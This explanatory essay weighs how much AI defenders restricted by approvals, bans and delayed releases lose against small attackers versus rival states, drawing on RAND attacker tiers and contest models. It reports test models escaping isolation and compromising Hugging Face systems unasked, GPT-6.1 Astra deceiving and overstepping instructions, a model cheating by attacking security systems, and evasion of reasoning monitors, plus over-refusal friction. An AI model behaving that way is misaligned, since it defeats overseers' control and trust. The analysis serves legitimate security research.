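# Restricted AI Defenders Against Rival States and Against Small Attackers

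## What a capability-restricted defender is and why the attacker's size matters

A capability-restricted defender is a government, company or other organisation that protects itself with artificial intelligence (AI) but deliberately keeps that AI from using its full ability. It may forbid the AI certain actions, make it wait for a person's approval, or go without the newest version until safety tests are finished. Defenders usually set these limits because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably do only what people want. The usual worry is that attackers accept no such limits. How much the limits matter may depend heavily on who the attacker is.

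Suppose an electricity company runs an AI that watches its network for intruders. The AI may not touch machines outside that network, and it needs an engineer's approval before it disconnects anything. First, a gang of five people using a model they downloaded for free tries to break in and demand a ransom. Later, a foreign intelligence service attacks the same network with its own state-of-the-art AI, hundreds of specialists and no deadline. The company uses the same AI and rules both times. Against the gang, the company has more staff, more computing power and probably a better model, so it can wait ten minutes for an approval and still win. It has no such margin against the intelligence service, so the same delay may determine whether the attack succeeds.

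The two attackers differ first in the AI they can obtain. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that store what it learned. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, keep the weights of their frontier models on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so the company can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. Developers of open-weight models lack this control because anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, regard it as obvious that bad actors will strip the safeguards from such models and retrain them on malicious data. The gang's model therefore need not refuse anything, but it is probably somewhat less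 capable than frontier models, because a capability tends to appear in closed models first and in open-weight ones later (the delay is the open-weight lag).

The gang's gain from its download is called uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. Uplift doesn't measure how dangerous the attacker ends up being. Five amateurs who become mediocre hackers have had a large uplift but may still be no match for a well-run security team. An intelligence service that gains only a little from AI was already formidable.

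### The restrictions and what each one costs

Some defensive AI of this kind is already in use. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) describes models that learn what normal activity in a system looks like, flag departures from it and move to contain the threat. Banks use such models to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri wants similar protection for power grids and for laboratories that make DNA to order, where a model could halt production when a requested sequence resembles part of a pathogen. Much of the appeal is speed, since the AI can respond before any human notices a problem.

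Requiring human approval sacrifices some of that speed. OpenAI built a version of it into GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a monitor checks for actions that the user has not authorised. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the work continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. If a review is needed at night and nobody is there to do it, the paused task does not continue either.

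A ban on certain actions leaves gaps in the defender's coverage. If the electricity company's AI may never act outside the company's network, it cannot disable the server from which the attack comes. If it may never cut off a substation, it cannot isolate one that an intruder already controls. A larger budget does not close these gaps unless a person or some other tool can do the forbidden job. Such bans (excluded actions) therefore behave differently from restrictions that only make each unit of effort count for less (a proportional handicap).

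When limits on autonomy make an AI work in short, supervised steps, the number of engineers on shift caps how much of a network it can look after. Such limits can also disrupt long tasks. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity, when an agent (an AI that carries out a string of actions on its own) runs for an extended period.

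Refusing offensive tasks weakens a defender more than it might seem to, because security teams find their own weak points by attacking them. Zelikow and colleagues compare the problem to vaccine design, where scientists have to work with dangerous pathogens and sometimes make them, and they expect countermeasures to hostile AI to require similar work. Tests of Astra support this expectation. While OpenAI was measuring how well the model could exploit known flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown ones, which an AI that refused the exercise would have missed. OpenAI then began disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

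A defender's request and an attacker's can look identical. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure doesn't include defenders refused by mistake. OpenAI concedes that there will be some, and that at launch it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants.

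When a newer model is delayed, the defender goes without whatever it would have added. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human assistance. So the model fell short on staying within its instructions when left alone, which a defender would need it to do before letting it work through the night.

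After the shelving, defenders still had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only weeks before. They lost the difference between the two models for as long as the wait lasted. How much that matters depends on what attackers do in the meantime. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which rapid progress can favour those who find and fix flaws before offensive capabilities spread. Time spent on safety tests uses up part of that window and part of the open-weight lag. If a defender receives each new capability only after the open-weight version is out, the gang and the electricity company are working with the same quality of AI.

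GPT-6 Astra had most of these restrictions at once. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release. It trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it judged risky and offered the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. It also monitors all use of the model that involves tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost", which takes computing power that could have gone into the work itself.

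After the testers, however, OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work through a programme named Daybreak Blue. The restriction then depends on the user as much as on the model, and a defender whom the developer trusts may regain much of the capability withheld from the general public. A government that runs its own copy of a frontier model could regain even more. Two defenders who use the same model can therefore be capability-restricted to quite different degrees.

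### Why anyone would accept the handicap

One reason to restrict an AI defender is that unrestricted AI has already misbehaved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and delayed one large training run until 28 August. An electricity company that gave such a system unrestricted access to its network to keep out an intruder would risk the system compromising the network itself.

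Another argument, older and more theoretical, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. *Task AGI*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, distinguishes two designs. A task-based AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort, such as patching a set of servers. A "sovereign" pursues long-term goals in the real world on its own. If its goal is to keep the country safe, the work never ends, and it can always find a use for more resources and more control. The task-based design might be easier to make safe, partly because the AI can ask its user what an order means, before it starts or halfway through.

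*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* gives another reason, which is that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely and in a form that stays stable as the system changes. Developers would have to do this to build a sovereign that people could trust. An AI that follows instructions doesn't need the full specification. Its users can correct it as they go and use its help to keep it under control as it grows more capable.

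This case rests on "might be easier", which is weaker than it sounds. Carrying out one limited order without doing anything else that people would object to already requires a good grasp of what people object to, so part of the hard problem remains. One can even argue that limited orders are harder, because "what this person wants" could be a more natural thing for a machine to learn than "this task and no side effects". Asking the user helps only if the AI recognises that an order is ambiguous, a condition that *Task AGI* itself states.

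The evidence on obedience from real models is mixed. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That looks like progress from one generation to the next, but the later GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive and tended not to check back. These findings come from different tests and are hard to compare, but they give little reason to think that obedience improves automatically as capability does. Supervisors also can't rely on monitoring alone, because OpenAI found that Astra sometimes succeeds in evading the systems that monitor its reasoning when instructed to do so.

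A developer may well end up with an AI that is safe because it is limited, but the AI must still be useful. If less careful or hostile developers build AI of similar power without those restrictions, the restricted AI has to help keep them from doing grave damage, or its safety won't protect anyone for long. The attackers therefore determine the minimum strength the restricted AI needs.

### The split thesis and two ways to deny it

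The split thesis is that a capability-restricted defender is good enough against small actors but not against peer rivals. A small actor is an individual, terrorist cell or criminal group without a state's money, staff or protection. A peer rival is a state that can build or run AI close to the best in the world and has the intelligence and military services to use it. Many attackers fall between the two. RAND, an American research institute, grades attackers on a five-step scale from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

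The thesis rests mostly on how much capacity the defender can lose and still be ahead. If approvals and refusals halve what each hour of defensive work achieves, a defender with a hundred times a gang's resources still has the equivalent of fifty times as much, so the restrictions are a nuisance. But a defender who started level with a rival state is now at half its strength, which could decide the contest.

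A critic can attack either half of the thesis. The first objection is that small actors are becoming too dangerous. Zelikow and colleagues warn that AI may make less-skilled attackers more productive, so that dangers now limited to the most skilled or best-funded hackers spread more widely. Nouri points out that once open models of comparable power circulate freely, there is no practical way to stop a determined person from turning one into a weapon. Both points are about uplift, the capability that AI adds to an attacker, and a defender with enough slack could absorb a good deal of it.

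In a more serious version, the defender's slack hardly counts against some kinds of harm. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an essay on whether new technology favours attack or defence, sets out the pessimists' view that humans have weaknesses, mostly biological, that an attacking AI does not share and so need not spend anything to protect. Its example, which the author admits is crude, is an AI that poisons the atmosphere. People would have to live in sealed environments to survive, at enormous cost, while the attack might be much cheaper. Against this kind of harm, being a hundred times richer than the attacker may not be enough.

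Weak attackers may also be more willing to strike than their odds of success suggest. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes this point about misaligned AI, which might attempt an unlikely takeover if it expected its owners to delete it anyway. A terrorist cell that expects arrest could reason similarly, though the essay does not discuss that case.

The second way to deny the thesis is to argue that peer rivals will be manageable. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* observes that states have had a hard time keeping new technologies secret from each other. A state that gains an offensive advantage should therefore expect its competitors to copy it eventually. But the essay allows that even a short period of advantage might let one state subjugate another, in which case only later defenders would benefit from the lesson. A better reason for optimism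 may be that a state has territory and an economy that others can retaliate against, and it may hold back for fear that they will sabotage its AI projects in return.

A rival might also restrict its own AI, in which case the two handicaps would largely cancel out. AI companies already reason this way about each other. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable model in September 2026, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, later called for common safety standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). Such standards are enforceable in principle among companies under one government, but they are much harder to secure between hostile states. Zelikow and colleagues also expect that hostile states may develop models,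 or whole approaches, quite unlike anything private companies in democracies are building. A defender who counts on a rival's restraint needs some way to confirm it.

The two denials are independent, and both could be true. If they are, the split would be reversed. A restricted defender could tolerate the threat from the foreign intelligence service, which has a great deal to lose, but would face more danger from the five people with the download.

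## Ranking attackers by what they can do

A defender deciding how much protection to buy needs a finer ranking than "small" and "large", because most attackers are harder to classify than the gang of five or the foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on preventing the theft of frontier model weights, sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies.

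### The five operational capacities

OC1, the amateur level, describes one person with limited professional knowledge of computer security who spends several days and at most $1,000 on an attack, with no attack tools set up beforehand and no access to the target. It includes hobbyist hackers, as well as more skilled hackers who send the same attack to everyone without choosing specific targets.

An OC2 attacker is also one person, but is broadly capable and has several weeks, up to $10,000 and some personal hacking infrastructure. The attacker still starts without access to the target. Many professional hackers work at this level, and so do skilled groups when the target isn't a priority.

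At OC3, about ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million. They have major infrastructure from earlier attacks but no existing access to the target. RAND's examples include famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations and industrial spies. RAND also puts insiders here because it judged that defending against them takes a similar investment. A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a crime syndicate but already has access.

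OC4 covers the routine operations of a capable intelligence agency. In each one, around 100 people spend a year and up to $10 million. Their skills range from hacking to recruiting informants and physical operations. Their state gives them vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year.

OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most. In such an operation, about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public work for years and spend up to $1 billion. They also use infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades.

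The scale ranks operations, so one intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against an electricity company and reserve OC5 operations for a frontier AI developer. Small actors mostly operate between OC1 and OC3, and peer rivals can operate at OC4 and OC5. Middle-tier actors, such as state-protected gangs, are near the boundary between OC3 and OC4. The budgets probably understate what states can do, because a state reuses its tools and pays much less for each further attack than for the first.

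### Five security levels to match

RAND pairs each capacity with a security level. A system at SL1 can likely stop an OC1 operation, a system at SL2 can likely stop most OC2 operations, and so on. The claim is weaker at the highest level, SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

Each level adds to the one below. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor logins and regular updates. At SL2 the developer applies the basics everywhere and brings in outside testers. At SL3 it must assume that attackers have unexpected access or know of a flaw it has missed, so it runs an insider-threat programme and sets up two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, plus hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers, and the developer must keep all weights that aren't in production use on a network with no outside connection.

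In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

AI companies don't publish their security levels. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's blog post, puts them at roughly SL3. If these estimates are right, developers can probably stop most criminals from stealing their models, but not a determined intelligence service.

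### Which attacks each tier can carry out

To work out what each level needs, RAND listed 38 attacks that could help someone steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. It scored how feasible each attack was for attackers at each capacity. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The imagined victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection.

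Tricking employees (social engineering) scores 3 at OC1, so an amateur has a roughly even chance of success. It scores 4 at OC2 and 5 from OC3 up. Finding and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about, scores 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 from OC1 to OC5. Bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. Getting an agent hired by the target scores 1 up to OC3, then 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5.

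In RAND's scoring, an OC1 attacker has no attacks that score 4 or more, OC2 has two, OC3 has 13, OC4 has 18 and OC5 has 29. Moving from OC2 to OC3 adds 11 attacks, but moving from OC3 to OC4, where intelligence agencies come in, adds only five. This fits poorly with a simple split between small actors and states, because a crime syndicate looks closer to an intelligence agency than to a lone hacker. But these scores are for a poorly protected victim, who would lose to either a syndicate or a state. The difference between the two matters more when the victim has good defences. Eight attacks score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4, including planting an employee, evading physical access controls and picking up signals that leak from equipment.

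The scores are rough averages of opinion, and "success" means only that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights. Each score also covers a single operation, so the scores understate the risk when there are many attackers. If ten amateurs each have a 20% chance and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. RAND thinks the scores may also underestimate states, because their best operations rarely become public.

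### From weights to research insights

A rival may want the knowledge behind a model as much as the model itself. In another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same five capacities to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They match OC1 to OC5 with five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. With the help of 20 experts, they also identified 44 ways to steal these insights. Six are new, including drawing a researcher into conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

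The lowest tiers of attackers are more dangerous to insights than to weights, because an important idea may be short enough to share in a phone call, while a frontier model's weights fill terabytes. The experts judged several attacks feasible even for OC1 because these attacks exploit the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems. The main remedy is to share each piece of research only with the people who need it. At ISL5, nobody may work across two of the most sensitive areas.

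How much a thief gains depends on the thief's other resources. Stolen weights are usable at once, whereas a training recipe needs computing power, data and engineers. An amateur (OC1) could do little with the recipe except sell it, possibly to a peer rival (OC5), which it could save years of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state with good engineers but too few chips would therefore benefit most from a stolen recipe.

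### What budgets and headcounts leave out

RAND defined its tiers by money, people, time and access. Whether a restricted AI can defend against an attacker also depends on which model the attacker can run.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that open-weight models are on average less capable than closed ones. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, open-weight models speed up expert hackers' work but don't run whole campaigns unaided. Some attackers use closed models instead. Lawfare cites a single hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Others may buy illicitly resold access, which gives them a better model until the developer notices.

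A thief with the weights has no such worry, and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power to run it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work on weights, estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that stealing them saves hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, although RAND counts one or two earlier leaks of leading models. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability by distillation, training a cheaper model on the better one's answers. RAND gave this a score of only 3 even at OC5. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that American developers were warning the authorities about it by September 2026. Developers may be able to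 stop direct attempts, but it is harder to catch a rival who buys other people's conversations with the model.

Computing power widens the gap between tiers. In 2024 RAND estimated the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At half a cent, an OC1 budget buys 200 million tokens and an OC5 budget buys 200 trillion. But *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, lists the rising cost of running frontier models as one reason AI may come to favour attackers. An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to cover every system it owns.

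The scale measures physical violence poorly. RAND scored break-ins as a way of stealing weights, so a terrorist cell that can blow up a substation but can't hack would still rank as OC1. The same problem arises within hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied real attacks for Anthropic and found patterns that cast doubt on whether technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk an attacker poses. How much an attacker fears punishment is also separate from what it can do.

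The table adds these four factors to RAND's tiers. The entries are rough judgements based on the definitions and are not RAND's own ratings.

| Tier | Model the attacker can run | Computing power | Physical action | Can threats deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | Open-weight, or an ordinary account on a closed model | A home computer or a little rented time | What one person can do, regardless of hacking skill | Somewhat, if arrest seems likely |
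| OC2: lone professional | Open-weight without safeguards, or resold access | A few thousand dollars' worth | As for OC1 | Somewhat, if police can reach the attacker |
| OC3: syndicate, terrorist group or insider | As for OC2, or a copy an insider has taken | Enough to run a large model for months | Bribery, extortion, planted devices; violence by terrorists | Criminals more than terrorists |
| OC4: routine state operation | State-owned, open-weight or stolen models | State data centres | Trained agents, burglary, sabotage | Yes, if the victim can establish who did it |
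| OC5: top-priority state operation | Its own frontier model, if it has one, plus stolen ones | Up to frontier scale | Anything up to military force | Yes, but it can retaliate in turn |

The condition "if it has one" matters because a state can be capable of an OC5 operation without having a frontier AI developer. It might mount such an operation to steal a frontier model that it can't build itself.

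### A defender built for OC3

Suppose the developer of the electricity company's AI protects the model's weights at SL3. An OC2 hacker would have the best chance of breaking into an ordinary company through outdated software or gullible staff. But this developer updates its software very often and requires hardware keys for sensitive access, so a stolen password isn't enough. The hacker might get into an employee's laptop or email but would probably not reach the weights.

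An OC3 syndicate can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or hide malicious code in software that the developer uses. RAND expects SL3 to stop such a group in most cases but gives no percentage. A defender built for OC3 can still lose if enough groups try. For example, if the defence works nine times out of ten and ten syndicates try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

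An OC5 operation would probably get the weights. RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters scores above 1, so SL3 contains few measures specifically against attacks beyond a syndicate's reach. Three of those attacks score 5 at OC5: planting an employee, evading physical access controls and exerting leverage over the organisation. The insider-threat programme might catch the planted employee, but the state could also use its large stock of zero-days to break through two layers of security. RAND requires four layers at SL4 partly for this reason. After the theft, the state could run the electricity company's defensive AI without any of its restrictions.

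### When an attacker moves up a tier

The main weakness of tiers is that an attacker can outgrow its tier before defenders notice. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, run from September 2025 to January 2026, in which 157 people were given hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

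RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, a fiftieth of an OC1 budget. The person directing it needed no knowledge of hacking, whereas people with technical training had failed at the same attacks a few months earlier. Nobody was defending the target systems, however, so the result doesn't show that a novice could beat a staffed security team.

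RAND anticipated part of this by marking seven of its 38 attacks as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and distillation, but it didn't mark the discovery of zero-days. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser by itself, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic restricted access, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor on the day of its limited release. A defender could have learned very little from that group's budget and headcount about what it could now attack.

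Many organisations also rely on skilled attackers being scarce. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, points out that a company with 50 employees may be safe from experts only because they have more valuable targets. If AI makes expertise widely available, the company loses that protection even if it has changed nothing itself. States could benefit too. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts among the reasons cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects. If AI agents made up for that shortage, an OC4 operation could have something like an OC5 operation's workforce.

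A theft could move many attackers up the ranking at once. If a thief published a frontier model's weights, every gang with enough hardware could run it, and the open-weight lag for that model would be zero.

Defences at the top of the scale take much longer to improve. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to prepare. After that preparation, they want developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5 on the present course. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

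AI raises only some parts of an attacker's rating. It can supply a gang with skill and labour, but not with legal cover, intercepted phone calls or a network of spies built up over decades. A gang might therefore hack at the level of OC4 and remain at OC2 in everything else. RAND's scale can't represent this, because each tier by definition includes all the capacities of the tiers below. A defender would do better to rate each kind of attack separately and to redo the hacking ratings every few months. The ratings for bribery and burglary can probably wait longer.

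## How the resource gap changes the defender's odds

The defender's odds depend on the attacker's rating and on what the defender can still use against that attacker after the restrictions. The resource ratio (the defender's resources divided by the attacker's) might be 1,000 to 1 against the gang of five and close to 1 to 1 against a rival state. One argument from AI safety research implies that a side with a lead as large as 1,000 to 1 should stay ahead, and restrictions do most of their damage where that argument fails.

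### Why 99% of the resources might be enough

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which people control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with theirs, controls the other 1%. Jessica Taylor had argued that people could expect to keep 99% of the influence over the future in such a world, because they could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI.

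The argument works only if a group can match whatever the AI does. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent to any plan an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, and that equivalent gains about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it. "Stealing" is a term from game theory and involves no spying. The group's own AI looks for good plans the same way the unaligned one does.

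Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to serve as a default, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. Several apply to a capability-restricted defender. If the AI spends all its resources on gaining influence and people spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. An agent with no scruples about how it acquires resources could gain more than one with scruples. An AI without people's biological weaknesses can also make threats that people can't make in return.

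Requiring human approval and limiting autonomy weaken the symmetry, because each of the 99 groups can still copy the AI's plan but carries it out less well. A ban removes the symmetry for any plan that needs the forbidden action. The majority can also stop the minority instead of copying it, as the police do with gangs, but only if it knows the minority exists. If a small group hides until it can land one decisive blow, the other 99 can't copy the plan, because they don't know whom to strike.

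### Whether an obedient AI can keep up

In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai objected that the default is too generous to corrigible AI (AI that lets people correct it or shut it down). Such an AI respects its user's wishes, even mistaken ones, and an unaligned AI can exploit those mistakes. The user may also not understand a subtle plan well enough to want its equivalent.

Christiano replied that the user would give the AI a broad goal, such as making money and staying in control of it, rather than an order as narrow as starting a car company. The AI would then work out which resources matter, using everything an unaligned AI could learn about them. If the user came to expect rivals to gather more useful resources, the AI would serve the user better by doing what the rivals did.

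Dai replied that a person playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that the AI is getting better positions but be unable to stop it. The only remedy is to let another AI, one that plays purely to win, make every decision. The two never settled the disagreement. Dai suspected that Christiano had narrow orders in mind when arguing that such an AI is safe, and broad ones when arguing that it can compete. Christiano doubted that this concealed an important problem.

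For a restricted defender, Dai's objection is stronger than Christiano's reply, because the reply depends on the AI being free to choose its own means. The electricity company's AI doesn't have that freedom if an engineer has to approve them. This might not matter against a weak opponent, though, just as a decent chess player who insists on understanding every move before making it will still beat a beginner.

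### Turning the gap into a probability

Economists describe such struggles with a contest success function, a formula that gives an attack's expected success from what attacker and defender each invest. A very simple one is

p = A / (A + hD)

Here p is the attacker's chance of success, A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's. The proportional handicap h is 1 for an unrestricted defender and 0.5 if restrictions halve what each unit of defensive effort achieves.

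A race between attacker and defender leads to a formula of the same form. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models the two searching for the same flaw, each at a steady average rate. The attacker's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Suppose the electricity company needs one day on average to find and fix a flaw, and the gang needs ten days to find and exploit it. The gang wins about 9% of the time. If approvals double the company's average to two days, the gang wins about 17% of the time.

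The table applies the formula to four gaps. The numbers are illustrations, and 0.5 is simply a round figure for the handicap.

| Defender's resources to attacker's | Attacker's chance, unrestricted defender | Attacker's chance, h = 0.5 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 17% | 7.6 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 16.7 |

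The last column illustrates the split thesis. The restriction barely reduces the defender's odds against a gang but reduces them a great deal against a peer. In relative terms the pattern reverses, since the gang's chance of success doubles while the peer's rises by only a third.

The last column also shows what a defender gives up by restricting its AI. Suppose an unrestricted AI has a 1% chance of wrecking the company's network, which would be as bad as a successful attack, and the restrictions remove this risk. At 1,000 to 1, the restrictions then prevent much more expected damage than they add. At 100 to 1, the two are roughly equal, and against a peer the restrictions add far more than they prevent. A company that could tell its attackers apart might therefore want to loosen the restrictions only when a state attacks, provided that it can trust its AI with the extra freedom during such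 an attack.

### A thousand small attempts

If 1,000 gangs each make one independent attempt against the restricted defender, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Against an unrestricted defender, it would be about 63%. On average, two attempts would succeed against the restricted defender and one against the unrestricted defender.

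How serious this objection to the split thesis is depends on the attackers' goals. A country can live with two successful ransom demands out of 1,000, but it might not recover from even one successful attempt to start a pandemic. Restrictions that look harmless when each attacker is considered separately can therefore be unacceptable for the worst kinds of harm, however large the resource ratio.

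If all 1,000 gangs use the same downloaded tool against the same software, their attempts won't be independent and will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where either all succeed or all fail, the chance of any success stays at 0.2%, but a success means 1,000 break-ins at once.

The calculation also assumes that every gang faces the defender's full strength. That is reasonable for a software patch, which blocks all of them equally, but not for an engineer's attention. If the gangs attack at once and the company must split its effort evenly among them, each gang faces a defender with resources equal to its own. With the handicap, each gang then has a 67% chance of success.

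*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) studies a related kind of dilution, in which a defender must spread its capacity to interpret warning signs across many systems. Dilution is nearly complete when analysts' attention is the limit, and slight when automated pipelines do the work and need few extra resources to cover another system. Requiring a person to approve each response pushes the defender towards complete dilution. Human approval may therefore weaken the defence only a little on an ordinary day but severely during a wave of small attacks.

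Sharing information can undo the dilution. In Bono's model, if a defender has ten separate systems that share nothing, an extra unit of the attacker's effort gains ten times as much, relative to an extra unit of defence, as it would against a defender with one system. If each system gets half the benefit of warnings from the others, the factor falls to about 1.8, and with full sharing the disadvantage disappears. These figures assume complete dilution and describe the start of the contest, before either side has invested in AI. They still suggest that restrictions can weaken the defender in a way the handicap h doesn't capture well. An AI that is allowed to look at only one system at a time, perhaps for privacy reasons, can't connect a strange login on one system with a strange file on another.

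### Counting flaws instead of comparing budgets

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the odds often change when both sides double their effort, contrary to the simple ratio formula. In their example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go round the half wall. Before the Second World War, France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan took advantage of the gap.

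Software has borders of this kind. Suppose that a system contains N flaws and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until there are none left. The defender finds min(N, D) of them, meaning D or N, whichever is smaller, and fixes them. It therefore misses a share of (N − min(N, D))/N. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws. If the two searches are unrelated, the share of the attacker's finds that the defender has missed is the same as the share it has missed overall. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is therefore

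E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If a system has 100 flaws and each unit of effort finds one, a defender with 90 units misses 10% of them. A gang with 5 units can then expect 0.5 zero-days, and a rival with 90 units can expect 9. If the defender is half as effective, it finds only 45 flaws and misses 55%, so the gang can expect 2.75 zero-days and the rival 49.5. Each attacker can expect 5.5 times as many zero-days as before, whereas in the ratio formula the same handicap could at most double an attacker's chance.

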